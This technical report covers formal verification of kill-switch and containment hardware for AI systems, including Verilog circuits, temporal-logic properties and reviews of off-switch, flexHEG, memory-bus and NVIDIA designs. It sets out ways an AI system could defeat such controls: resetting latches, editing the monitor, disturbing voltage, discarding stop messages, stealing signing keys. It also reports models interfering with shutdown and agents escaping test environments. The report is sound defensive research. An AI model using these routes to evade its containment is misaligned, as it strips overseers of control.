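# Formal verification of hardware that stops or contains an AI system

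## Why prove the hardware, and what a proof is

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a piece of hardware or software meets a written requirement in every situation that can arise. Chip makers have applied it to parts of their processors since the 1990s. Some researchers now propose using it for AI safety. They would build a small circuit that stops, limits or blocks what an AI system does, and prove that no signal arriving at the circuit can make the circuit fail to do this. This report calls such a circuit a safety circuit.

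One reason to use hardware is that today's emergency brakes for AI systems are programs, which another program with enough access can change. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes several. Under OpenAI's new procedure, an AI monitor reads an agent's reasoning text and alerts staff, who pause the agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. Programs like these are stored as bits in memory. Operating systems limit which program may write where, but people regularly find flaws in those limits, and a capable AI system that found one could edit the brake or switch it off. In tests, some models have interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down. In 2026, AI agents escaped their test environment and together compromised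 the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models.

Software has far fewer ways to interfere with a circuit than with another program. A circuit has no instructions to rewrite, because its behaviour depends on how its transistors are connected, and the factory fixes those connections. As long as the electronics work as designed, a program running beside the circuit can affect it only by changing the values on its input wires. That makes it realistic to ask what happens for every possible input.

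### A circuit with one stored bit

Digital circuits work with signals that are either 0 or 1. A gate computes an output from its current inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and an inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A flip-flop stores one bit and can change it only when the clock, a regular pulse, ticks. Time in the circuit therefore runs in steps called clock cycles. During each cycle, the gates compute the next stored values from the current ones and the circuit's inputs, and at the tick the flip-flops store the new values. In the MIT lecture slides *Formal Verification for Hardware Security*, Yan (2025) compares this to a program that consists of one big loop.

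One of the smallest possible safety circuits sits between an AI system's processor and the network. The processor raises a wire called `request` when it has a packet to send, and the packet leaves only if the circuit raises `allow`. A monitor (the person, program or model that decides when to intervene) raises `stop`. One stored bit, `stopped`, records that `stop` has been raised.

```
always @(posedge clk)
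  if (reset) stopped <= 0;
  else       stopped <= stopped | stop;

assign allow = request & ~stopped & ~stop;
```

At every tick, the first three lines set `stopped` to 0 if `reset` is on. Otherwise, they set it to 1 if it was already 1 or if `stop` is 1. The last line lets a packet through only when there is a request, no earlier stop and no stop in the current cycle. Engineers call this kind of code a register-transfer level (RTL) description. Design tools translate it into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them, and further steps turn the netlist into the layout that a factory manufactures. The netlist for this circuit would have one flip-flop and perhaps half a dozen gates.

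Verifying the circuit starts with writing a property, a precise statement about the circuit's signals over time that should hold in every possible run. A sensible property here is that if `stop` is 1 in any cycle, `allow` is 0 in that cycle and every later one.

To prove this, suppose `stop` is 1 in some cycle. Then `allow` is 0 in that cycle, because the last line lets `allow` be 1 only when `stop` is 0. At the tick, `stopped` becomes 1, and it stays 1 at every later tick whatever the other wires do. Since `allow` is 0 whenever `stopped` is 1, `allow` is 0 in every later cycle. The two values of the stored bit and the four combinations of `request` and `stop` make eight cases, and checking all eight proves the property for runs of any length. Testing every input sequence on the same two wires for just 100 cycles would mean trying 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

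But the argument did not cover the `reset` wire. If the AI system's software could pulse `reset`, `stopped` would return to 0 and packets would flow again. So the property holds only under the assumption that `reset` stays at 0 after start-up. An assumption is a condition on the circuit's inputs or surroundings that the proof takes for granted. Whether this one is true depends on what the designers connected to the reset wire. An adversary who gains control of that wire can defeat the circuit even though the proof is still valid.

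### What testing cannot reach

Most circuits have wider inputs than this one. A circuit that takes in two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need some 10²² years. Before manufacture, engineers must simulate the design in software, which is far slower. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reported that a full simulation of Intel's Core i7 processor ran at two to three clock cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion for the finished chip. All the simulation that a large server farm did before manufacture amounted to a few minutes of running time on one real processor.

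Testing well-chosen samples works well for ordinary products, because a fault that needs one odd combination in billions will affect few customers. An adversary, however, can search for that combination on purpose. Yan quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show that bugs are present but is a hopeless way to show that they are absent, and this limitation matters most when there is an adversary.

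Proof avoids checking every case separately by treating many cases as one. Harrison (2010) illustrates this in *Formal Methods at Intel* with a seven-input AND gate. Exhaustive testing takes 128 runs. But if one input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other six are, so a single run with that input at 0 and the other six marked "unknown" covers 64 cases. Seven such runs, one for each input, plus one with all inputs at 1, cover everything. Alternatively, one can put a variable on each input and compute the output once as a formula.

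An engineer gives the RTL, the property and the assumptions to a tool. Many tools turn these into a large true/false formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. Yan lists three possible outcomes: the tool proves the property, it finds a counterexample (a concrete sequence of inputs and states that violates the property), or the search does not finish.

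### Why not prove the model safe instead

A proof that the AI system itself will never misbehave would be worth far more than a proof about a switch, but Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, shows that no general method can supply one. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, leaves its off switch alone, and creates only successors that do the same. Nayebi supposes that an attacker has overwritten the agent's values, so the agent being checked could be any program. No checker can take an arbitrary agent and its environment and always determine correctly whether the agent might ever violate corrigibility.

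No checker can decide for every agent whether it will misbehave. For any computer program P, one can build an agent that idles unless P halts, and then performs one forbidden action. This agent misbehaves exactly when P halts, so a checker that worked on all agents could also decide whether any program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

The result excludes only a method that works for all agents over unlimited time, so there may still be a proof for a particular agent built with verification in mind. Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle one could check all their states. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that, because of this finiteness, if a safety property of a machine has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough adversary may find. In practice, finiteness helps very little with a large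 machine, because one gigabyte of memory can be in 2 to the power of eight billion different states. A safety circuit with a few hundred stored bits also has too many states to list, but its regular structure often permits an argument like the one for `stopped`, which doesn't require listing them.

The other obstacle is knowing what to prove. The property "`allow` is 0 from the first stop onwards" can be stated in one line, but there is no agreed formal definition of an AI system that does no harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how attackers might exploit AI, says that people often cannot state in advance the behaviour they want from an AI system, and so cannot verify it. The report calls this the specification problem.

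Nayebi sees three ways to respond to his result: restrict agents to a class that a checker can decide, accept probabilistic guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. He doubts that people would accept restricted agents, and argues for checks that look a limited number of steps ahead. With a safety circuit, the restriction applies to the circuit instead of the agent. The agent can be any program, because the proof represents it only as arbitrary values on `request`. If the property holds for all such values, it holds for a compromised agent and for one that nobody understands. But the conclusion is very narrow, and covers neither what the agent sent before the stop nor what it can do by a route that avoids the circuit.

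### From a division error to AI hardware

The chip industry took up hardware proofs because of an expensive mistake. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong because entries were missing from a lookup table. Intel said a faulty script had dropped five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which examines the circuitry itself, finds 16 missing entries, five of which cause wrong results, and traces them to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Harrison, who worked at Intel, says the bug led the company to invest considerably more in formal verification, and Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), also of Intel, date its focus on verifying arithmetic circuits to the same bug.

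The first large effort, on the floating-point circuits of the Pentium Pro, was a one-off research project. The work moved into the product team with the Pentium 4. For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues dropped coverage-driven testing of the execution cluster, which carries out the processor's computations, and relied mainly on proof. The cluster handles more than 2,700 distinct internal instructions, and verifying it took about twenty person-years. Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, fewer than in any other cluster, and none came from a false proof. One was missed because the specification treated an important condition as irrelevant. Another was in logic that nobody had yet verified. The third came from an error in the protocol between the execution cluster and the neighbouring memory cluster, which the execution cluster had followed correctly.

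By 2021, such verification had been standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades, according to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021). When Bar Kama and Kaivola used the same technique to search the execution cluster for ways data might leak, they found potential leaks that nobody had known about. Earlier proofs had addressed whether the circuit's results were correct, and a circuit can produce correct results while leaking secrets.

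This record is good evidence that engineers can prove useful things about circuits far larger than a safety circuit. It is weaker evidence about security, since most of the work aimed to catch accidental design errors. Formal verification also hasn't made whole chips work reliably on the first attempt. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that their first manufactured version succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens sells verification tools and benefits if the problem looks large, but the figure still suggests keeping the part that needs a proof small.

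The idea of using hardware verification for AI safety developed gradually. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* reported substantial scepticism among its workshop participants about formally verifying AI systems and suggested verifying components instead, especially hardware, because chip makers had used formal methods for decades. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) asked more specifically for a map of which properties manufacturers verify for which AI chips, under what assumptions, and who can see the evidence.

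Tegmark and Omohundro went much further by proposing "provably compliant hardware". Before such a device acts, secure circuitry checks that the action meets a formal specification. A graphics processor of this kind would run only programs that carry a machine-checkable proof that they comply. They present this as the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI, a claim that other researchers dispute. They also leave much of the hardware for others to work out, and their list of challenge problems includes a practical framework for provably compliant hardware and formal models of tamper detection. A safety circuit requires less, since it needs no proof about the AI system's code. So does a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. As Axios describes it, AI chips would work only while they held a valid operating licence, a signed authorisation that expires.

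### The links a claim must cross

Harrison divides verification into four levels: the actual requirements, the formal specification, the design model and the actual system. Mathematical proof connects the formal specification to the design model. Other kinds of evidence are needed to connect the requirements to the specification and the design model to the actual system. For a safety circuit, there are seven links between what is promised and what actually happens, and the circuit with one stored bit can fail at any of them.

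1. The guarantee is the promise in ordinary words, such as "after a stop, the AI system sends nothing". It fails if the machine has a second network port that bypasses the circuit.
2. The properties restate the guarantee in terms of signals. Had the engineer required `allow` to be 0 only in the cycles after `stop` rises, a circuit that let one last packet out would have passed.
3. The proof shows that the RTL has the properties, under the stated assumptions. With a careless assumption that `stop` never rises, the property above would hold of any circuit at all.
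4. The surrounding system has to make the assumptions true, which here means keeping the AI system's software away from `reset`.
5. The manufactured chip has to match the RTL. A design tool may introduce an error, or someone at the factory may add a hidden gate.
6. Physics comes in because 0 and 1 are really voltages. A well-timed dip in the power supply might flip `stopped` back to 0, an event that the RTL has no way to express.
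7. The trigger is the monitor's decision to raise `stop`. If the AI system deceives the monitor, `stop` stays at 0 and every packet goes out, just as the RTL prescribes.

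## Choose what the circuit must enforce, against whom, and where it sits

The proof about `stopped` assumed that the AI system could not affect the `reset` wire. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what the AI system, or anyone helping it, can do. Engineers should settle this before they write any property, because it determines which wires may carry any value in the proof and which ones they may make assumptions about.

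### What the adversary can do

Suppose the circuit sits on the same chip as the processor that runs the AI system, between that processor and the network port. The weakest adversary is a program on the processor. It can set `request` to any value in any cycle, which the proof already covers. It can also write to any control register that the chip's designers opened to software. Chips have many such registers, and some reset other parts of the chip. If one drives the circuit's `reset` wire, the program can clear `stopped` without exploiting any bug.

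A program can also act through other devices. Network cards, storage drives and graphics processors can read and write main memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes a security service that runs on a separate card and reads selected parts of a server's memory this way, without needing any program on the server. An adversary who controlled such a card could read the same memory and, if the card had write access, change it. The circuit with one stored bit has no memory address, so the adversary can't use this access to change `stopped`. But if the monitor is a program whose code sits in memory that the card can write to, the adversary can edit the monitor.

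Programs also have physical effects. Heavy computation heats a chip and increases the current it draws, and a sudden change of load makes its supply voltage dip. In some memory chips, a program that reads the same rows often enough can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. An AI system that chooses its own workload therefore has some influence over the voltage and temperature of every circuit nearby, and RTL does not describe voltage or temperature.

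A person with physical access can also cut the wire that carries `stop`, replace the power supply or, with a focused ion beam, edit single connections inside the chip. Someone with influence over the design can change the RTL after the proof, or the layout before manufacture, to add a gate that opens when a rare pattern appears on `request`. This used to require a person inside the chip company or one of its suppliers. An AI system that writes RTL for the company, or runs its design tools, now has some of the same access.

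### The AI system and the chip's owner

In most published designs for AI hardware, the adversary is a human owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that need a licence to run and chips that report their location so that governments can tell whether an exported chip has reached a banned buyer. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, plans mainly for a secret project with a billion dollars and hardware experts that tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips. The more ambitious version of that plan covers a state that unlocks the chips openly and may have helped make them.

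Defences against physical tampering include sealed enclosures and circuits too fine for an ion beam to edit. These aren't needed against an AI system that can act only through software. In that case, the people around the machine are on the defender's side and can inspect the seals, keep the signal wire connected and cut the power. When the owner is the adversary, the defender may have nobody on site to do this.

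In other respects, the AI system is the harder opponent. An owner trying to train a large model needs thousands of working chips, so unlocking three of them achieves little. An AI system trying to copy itself out of a data centre might need only one open network port for a few minutes. A defence that fails on one chip in a thousand could therefore work very well against the owner but still not contain the AI system. A software attack also takes almost no effort to repeat, and if it works on one chip, it works on every identical chip.

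Some designs treat the AI system as the adversary. One is Guillotine, a hypervisor by Mickens, Radway and Netravali. A hypervisor is a layer of software that runs beneath operating systems and keeps them apart. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes Guillotine as a containment chamber for powerful models, with hardware enforcement, fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant, and no connection to outside networks.

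The two kinds of adversary can also work together. An AI system might persuade or pay a technician, and an owner might want the AI system to keep running. For the circuit with one stored bit, designers could reasonably assume that the adversary controls all software on the processor and every device that can write to its memory. They would then assume that the adversary has no physical access or influence over the design, and rely on guards and audits to make those assumptions hold. They can't rule out effects on voltage and heat as easily, because the AI system must be able to compute, and computing affects both.

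### When no signal arrives

If someone cuts the `stop` wire so that it always reads 0, the circuit lets packets through for ever. It runs by default and needs a signal to stop. The alternative is a circuit that stops by default and needs a signal to continue, like the handle that a train driver has to keep holding. Here is a version of the network circuit that works this way:

```
always @(posedge clk)
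  if (reset)       allowance <= 0;
  else if (renew)  allowance <= 1000;
  else if (allow)  allowance <= allowance - 1;

assign allow = request & (allowance != 0);
```

The monitor now raises a wire called `renew` whenever it allows the AI system to continue. This sets a counter, `allowance`, to 1,000. Each packet sent lowers the counter by one, and no packet can leave when the counter is at 0. The property to prove is that at most 1,000 packets go out after the last cycle in which `renew` is 1.

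The change also alters the proof's assumptions. A pulse on `reset`, which reopens the network in the original circuit, closes it in this one by setting the allowance to 0. The proof still depends on `reset` coming on once at power-up, because a flip-flop can hold either value before that, but it no longer depends on the AI system being unable to reach that wire afterwards. It now depends on the AI system being unable to raise `renew`. An adversary can defeat the original circuit by blocking a signal but has to forge one to defeat this circuit, and cryptography is much better at preventing forgery than at guaranteeing delivery.

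Petrie chose stop by default for a related reason. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place that someone has shielded and taken offline. Cloud services offer a software version of the same idea. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving agents credentials that expire, so they don't run indefinitely.

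If a circuit stops an AI system by default, a broken network cable will eventually halt a hospital's system even when it is behaving properly. A larger allowance makes such accidents rarer, but it also lets a misbehaving system run for longer after people have decided to stop it. Designers can reduce this conflict by combining the allowance with a latch like `stopped` in one circuit. The latch acts at once if the stop signal gets through, and the allowance limits how much longer the system can run if it doesn't.

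### Inside the chip's arithmetic

Petrie's off-switch is a stop-by-default design that puts the check into the computation itself. Thousands of small security blocks sit all over the AI chip. Each one performs a simple operation that the chip depends on, such as adding numbers, or sending a packet of data left or right according to the first bit of its address. A block works as follows:

1. At power-on, its allowance is 0 and it does not perform its operation.
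2. It generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it will use only once. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose timing varies unpredictably.
3. Other logic on the chip collects the nonces and sends them, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator.
4. The authoriser signs the nonce with a private key and returns the result, which is the licence.
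5. The block checks the signature with a public key that the factory has wired into the circuit. If the licence is valid for the current nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at 0 the block stops performing it.

If any block stops, the chip produces wrong results, so an attacker has to bypass nearly all the blocks without damaging the surrounding logic. Most of a block is the signature check, which takes roughly 9,000 gates. Petrie counts four transistors per gate and estimates about 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

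One proof could cover all the blocks, because they could all come from the same RTL. The proof matters because copying a circuit 10,000 times also copies its mistakes. If some odd sequence of inputs made a block accept a licence twice, a program that found the sequence could use it on every block in turn, and the number of blocks would hardly slow it down. Redundancy is meant for an attacker who has to break each block separately with a laser or an ion beam, and how well it works against them depends on physics. A proof deals with flaws that all the blocks share. Petrie also suggests mixing several block designs on one chip, so that a single weakness can't unlock everything.

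Such a proof would have to assume that nonces never repeat. RTL does not represent randomness, so a SAT solver treats the nonce as an input that can take any value. Without the assumption, the solver would soon find a run in which a nonce repeats and an old licence works again. Engineers therefore have to justify the assumption statistically. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵, given 36 trillion earlier licences. (The factors listed for that total multiply to 3.6 trillion, which makes a match even less likely.) The estimate holds only while the oscillator is random, and an attacker may try to bias it.

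Another version of the block replaces the random number with the block's identity and a count of the licences used. The count is stored in antifuses, components that a high voltage changes permanently. A solver could prove that the count never repeats, assuming every write succeeds. However, the high voltage comes from outside the block, and Petrie notes that an attacker might disable it. The count would then stop increasing and the old licence would work again, even though the proof would still be valid under its assumption. The block could prevent this by reading back the new bit before raising its allowance.

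A program running on the chip could attempt some of the attacks Petrie lists. It might reuse a licence, or arrange its computation to use only parts of the chip that no block controls. The proposed defence against the second attack is to audit the chip's layout, since a proof about one block would not rule that attack out. An AI system might also steal the signing key from the authoriser's computers and issue licences to itself, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign.

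The design is slow to stop an AI system in an emergency. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate users. An authoriser who discovers that an AI system is misbehaving can withhold the next licence, but the chip can keep running until it uses up its remaining allowance. Because the allowance counts operations, a chip that sits idle with its power on keeps its allowance indefinitely.

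### On the chip's data path

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, checks what the chip is computing. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, designed it to let AI developers prove claims about how they use chips to a regulator or a rival country without revealing how they build their models. For example, a developer could prove a claim about how many arithmetic operations went into a training run.

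A separate Guarantee Processor checks data about the workload against a set of rules. In the strongest version, an interlock gives it direct access to the AI chip's data path, so nobody has to trust what happens inside the AI chip. One way to build this is to modify the network interface controller, which connects the chip to other machines. A secure enclosure protects the hardware against tampering. If the aim is only to verify past use, the enclosure just needs to show traces of tampering, but if the guarantee concerns future use, it should permanently disable the AI chip before an attacker can bypass the rules.

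The rules can change if enough of the parties named in advance approve. This is useful for a treaty that has to last, but it complicates verification, because a proof about the current rules doesn't cover later ones. Engineers could prove the permanent parts once, showing that the interlock passes data only with the Guarantee Processor's approval and that an update takes effect only with enough valid signatures. They would then have to check each new set of rules separately.

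The rules also determine what happens when contact is lost. The Guarantee Processor works locally, so a rule that blocks certain workloads needs no outside signal, and other workloads can keep running. A rule that required a new licence every week would stop the chip if none arrived. It would also need a clock that the adversary can't slow down, and accurate timekeeping is one of the 25 requirements that Petrie and Aarne set for the system. The off-switch with security blocks counts operations instead of time, so it doesn't need such a clock.

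Where the hardware sits affects how soon it could be used. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new AI chips with flexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Adding a separate component to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker could detach it more easily, or feed it false data if its connection ran through other parts. Changing only the firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, needs no new hardware. But on devices without the right protection, an attacker can load a different version by disturbing the voltage while the device checks the firmware's signature. An AI system limited to software could do this only if its workload could disturb the voltage at exactly the right moment.

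### On the memory bus

Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton senior thesis, puts a switch on the wires that carry data from a graphics processor (GPU) to its memory. The switch reads this traffic, and software has no command or register through which to address it. To stop the GPU, a monitor outside it prepares a 64-byte message using a secret key that the switch also holds. The encryption method, ChaCha20-Poly1305, lets the switch detect any message that someone has forged or altered. A counter in the message prevents anyone from recording it and using it again. When the message crosses the bus and passes these checks, the switch disables the GPU's computation or slows it down. (Malek (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch*, another Princeton thesis, concentrates on limits inside the chip that reduce AI performance.)

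Authentication takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds on a GPU running at a billion cycles a second. That is far quicker than waiting for a licence to expire. The module takes up less than a millionth of the GPU's area.

But the switch lets the GPU run unless it receives a stop message, and that message has to reach the GPU's memory as data. An AI system that controls the software supplying this data can discard the message if it can recognise it. Forzani tried to disguise the message as ordinary sentences whose embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents meaning, encode the 64 bytes. Recovering the bytes takes a full run of a language model. The disguise was imperfect because the sentences were statistically unusual enough to detect and the decoding program behaved differently from normal use of the model. A stop-by-default version would need no disguise,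 because the message would be a permission to continue and the AI system would have reason to deliver it.

The thesis also describes the switch as having "toggle semantics", which suggests that each valid message reverses its state. If so, a monitor that sent a second stop message in case the first had failed would turn the GPU back on if the first had worked. The circuit with one stored bit avoids this, because raising `stop` twice has the same effect as raising it once.

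Forzani wrote the switch in RTL for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and reports verifying authentication, the rejection of repeated messages, and toggling. Hardware engineers use "verify" for both simulation and proof, and it is unclear from the abstract which Forzani did. Without a statement of what was proved and under what assumptions, it is safer to assume these were simulation tests.

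### On the path to the model

NVIDIA already offers a product that separates an AI agent from the system that polices it. On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) presented its Open Agent Safety Platform as a response to agents that had broken out of their test environments. One part, OpenShell, is software that runs an agent in a restricted environment. The other, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic.

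In NVIDIA's reference design, the agent's programs run on one set of processors and the AI model on another. The agent's requests can reach the model only through BlueField-4, where, according to a technical post of 21 October by NVIDIA (2026), a gateway inspects the traffic in both directions. Sentry also reads memory on the agent's side to check the environment in which the agent runs. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to leave its software boundary. NVIDIA says this takes milliseconds, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026). HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted that the company had given few details of what this means.

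Sentry is a program, despite the talk of enforcement in silicon, and NVIDIA itself calls it a security software framework. It runs on separate hardware, so an agent that takes over the server still has to break into BlueField-4. But the agent writes some of the traffic that Sentry inspects, so a bug in the inspection software could give it a way in. NVIDIA built the gateway on Envoy, a general-purpose open-source network program. A proof that no traffic could disable Sentry would have to cover Envoy, everything else Sentry relies on, and the chip it runs on.

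If BlueField-4 loses power, the agent loses its only path to the model, which amounts to stopping by default. If only Sentry's software crashes, the path might close or stay open depending on how engineers configured it, so a buyer should ask which. Closing the path stops only new decisions by the model, so a script that the agent has already started on the server can keep running until something else stops it.

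The formal verification NVIDIA has described concerns OpenShell. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) explains how to translate an agent's permissions into logical formulas and check them with Z3, a solver that extends SAT solving to numbers, text and other types of data. Z3 can prove, for example, that a proposed change to the permissions would not let the agent reach anything new. Such a proof applies to the written policy. It assumes that OpenShell enforces the policy correctly, and it doesn't extend to Sentry or BlueField-4.

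### How much there would be to prove

| Design | What users have to trust | If the signal is lost | What a proof would have to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch (Petrie) | Signing keys, source of nonces, factory | Stops once the allowance runs out | Roughly 9,000 gates for each type of block, plus the claim that blocks control every data path |
| FlexHEG (Petrie and Aarne) | Guarantee Processor, enclosure, parties who approve updates | Depends on the rules | Interlock, a general-purpose processor, its software and update process |
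| Memory-bus switch (Forzani) | Monitor, secret key, software that delivers the message | Keeps running | One authentication module and its connection to the GPU |
| Sentry (NVIDIA) | BlueField-4, its software, the policies | Stops if BlueField-4 loses power; otherwise depends on configuration | A complete networked computer |

As of October 2026, none of these four designs appears to have a published formal proof. Petrie argues for the off-switch by listing attacks and a countermeasure for each. Petrie and Aarne compare options and outline a plan for developing flexHEG, so in 2025 there was no finished circuit to verify. Published proofs exist for smaller devices with a related purpose, such as GAROTA, a security design for microcontrollers.

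The amount of logic to prove depends partly on how designers divide the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends separating fast, complicated hardware from a minimal set of security-critical parts that only do simple tasks, such as comparing data and controlling what gets through. TrustGuard, an earlier research design, likewise puts a small checking chip between a processor and the outside world.

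Sentry could use the same division. Its software would still decide which agents to stop. A circuit like the one with a single stored bit would sit on the link to the model, and Sentry would drive its `stop` wire. An agent that took over Sentry's software after `stop` was raised could not reopen the link, as long as that software had no access to `reset`. An agent that took over the software before then would still get through.

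## Write the guarantee as properties a solver can check

A SAT solver can't check a guarantee such as "the AI system stops when told to". The solver needs conditions on named signals that every run of the circuit either meets or breaks. To write these conditions, engineers have to decide details that the guarantee leaves open, such as whether an operation may still go ahead in the same clock cycle as the stop.

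### A licence counter

The example here is a simplified version of Petrie's security block with an extra stop signal. It stores an 8-bit allowance `a`, the number of operations the AI chip may still perform. The allowance is 0 after a reset. A licence sets it to 200 and a stop sets it to 0. If both arrive in the same cycle, the circuit ignores the licence. The chip has two ports, each able to perform one operation per cycle, and each operation lowers the allowance by 1. Neither port operates in a cycle when the circuit accepts a licence or receives a stop.

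```
assign accept = valid & ~stop;

assign op1 = req1 & ~stop & ~accept & (a >= 1);
assign op2 = req2 & ~stop & ~accept & (a >= 1);

always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)        a <= 0;
  else if (stop)    a <= 0;
  else if (accept)  a <= 200;
  else              a <= a - op1 - op2;
```

The AI system's processor raises `req1` or `req2` to request an operation on port 1 or port 2, and `op1` or `op2` is 1 when that port performs one. A separate signature checker raises `valid` when it has approved a licence.

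This version has a flaw. Both ports may operate whenever the allowance is above 0, so with one unit left they can perform two operations in the same cycle. The corrected version changes one line:

```
assign op2 = req2 & ~stop & ~accept & (a >= 2);
```

The two versions behave differently only when `a` is 1. A test that keeps both ports busy would not reveal the difference, because the allowance then falls by 2 each cycle, from 200 to 0, and is never 1. With the correction, port 2 can no longer use the last unit even when port 1 is idle, which is a small drawback.

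### Three demands in temporal logic

The counter should meet three demands:

- **P1:** Without an accepted licence, the allowance never rises.
- **P2:** After a stop, neither port operates until the circuit accepts a licence.
- **P3:** The two ports together never perform more than 200 operations after the last accepted licence.

Each property concerns how signals change over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such statements that adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) uses five of these added operators to specify a security design for microcontrollers. SystemVerilog, a language in which engineers write RTL, has an equivalent for each of the five.

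| LTL | Name | When it is true | SystemVerilog |
|---|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds in the next cycle | `nexttime p` |
| G p | globally | p holds now and in every later cycle | `always p` |
| F p | future | p holds now or in some later cycle | `s_eventually p` |
| p U q | until | q holds now or later, and p holds in every cycle before that | `p s_until q` |
| p W q | weak until | as p U q, but if q never holds, p must hold for ever | `p until q` |

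With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if ... then", the demands become:

```
P1:  G( ¬accept → X(a) ≤ a )
P2:  G( stop → ((¬op1 ∧ ¬op2) W accept) )
P3:  G( u ≤ 200 )
```

P1 requires that whenever the circuit accepts no licence, the allowance does not rise in the next cycle. LTL handles only statements that are true or false, so P1 is shorthand for 256 formulas, one for each value k of the allowance. Each formula requires that if `a` is k and the circuit accepts no licence, `a` is at most k in the next cycle. A subtraction can violate P1 by raising the allowance, because an 8-bit number that drops below 0 wraps round to 255.

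P2 uses weak "until" (W). Strong "until" (U) would also require that a licence eventually arrives. The circuit can't make that happen, and people who have just stopped a dangerous AI system may not want it to.

P3 refers to a number that the circuit doesn't store. Engineers therefore add a variable, `u`, to the model they give the solver:

```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset | accept)  u <= 0;
  else                 u <= u + op1 + op2;
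```

Nothing in the circuit reads `u`, so adding it can't change how the circuit behaves, and engineers leave it out of the manufactured chip. `u` counts the operations directly instead of relying on `a`, whose arithmetic might be wrong. Eight bits are enough for `u` because it rises by at most 2 per cycle, so it would reach 201 or 202, and break P3, before it could wrap round to 0.

The three properties rule out different failures. A circuit that never subtracted from the allowance would satisfy P1 and P2 but could run forever on one licence, and only P3 rules it out. A circuit that ignored stops could satisfy P1 and P3 but not P2. A circuit whose ports never operate would satisfy all three, so a full specification must also require that licensed work goes ahead.

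### The same demands as assertions

An assertion is a property written in a form that verification tools can read. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, report that about 80% of projects that use assertions write them in SystemVerilog. For the licence counter, they are:

```
// P1
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  !accept |=> a <= $past(a));

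// P2
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  stop |-> ((!op1 && !op2) until accept));

// P3
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
  u <= 200);
```

`assert property` makes the tool start a check in every cycle, which has the same effect as G. `@(posedge clk)` means that the tool reads the signals at each tick of the clock. Inside an assertion, `<=` means "at most", but in the circuit's own code it stores a value in a flip-flop.

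Both arrows mean "if ... then". With `|->`, the condition on the right must hold from the same cycle as the one on the left, and with `|=>`, from the next cycle. `$past(a)` is the value of `a` one cycle earlier. So for each cycle without a licence, P1 compares the allowance in the next cycle with the allowance in that cycle.

One wrong character can change what a proof establishes. If P2 used `|=>` instead of `|->`, it would not constrain the cycle in which `stop` arrives, and a circuit that let both ports operate in that cycle would pass. Both versions are valid SystemVerilog, so the tool would not report an error. This is a problem for the growing number of programs that use language models to turn written specifications into assertions. Zheng and colleagues point out that an assertion must have valid syntax, match the intended requirement, and refer to the right signals in the right cycles.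 A tool can check the syntax, but someone who knows what the circuit is for has to check the rest.

The clause `disable iff (reset)` cancels a check while `reset` is on. P3 needs it because the flip-flops that hold `u` could contain any value before the first reset, so the solver could report a meaningless violation with `u` at 255. Engineers use the clause routinely, and an assertion for an ARM processor in Yan's slides has a similar one.

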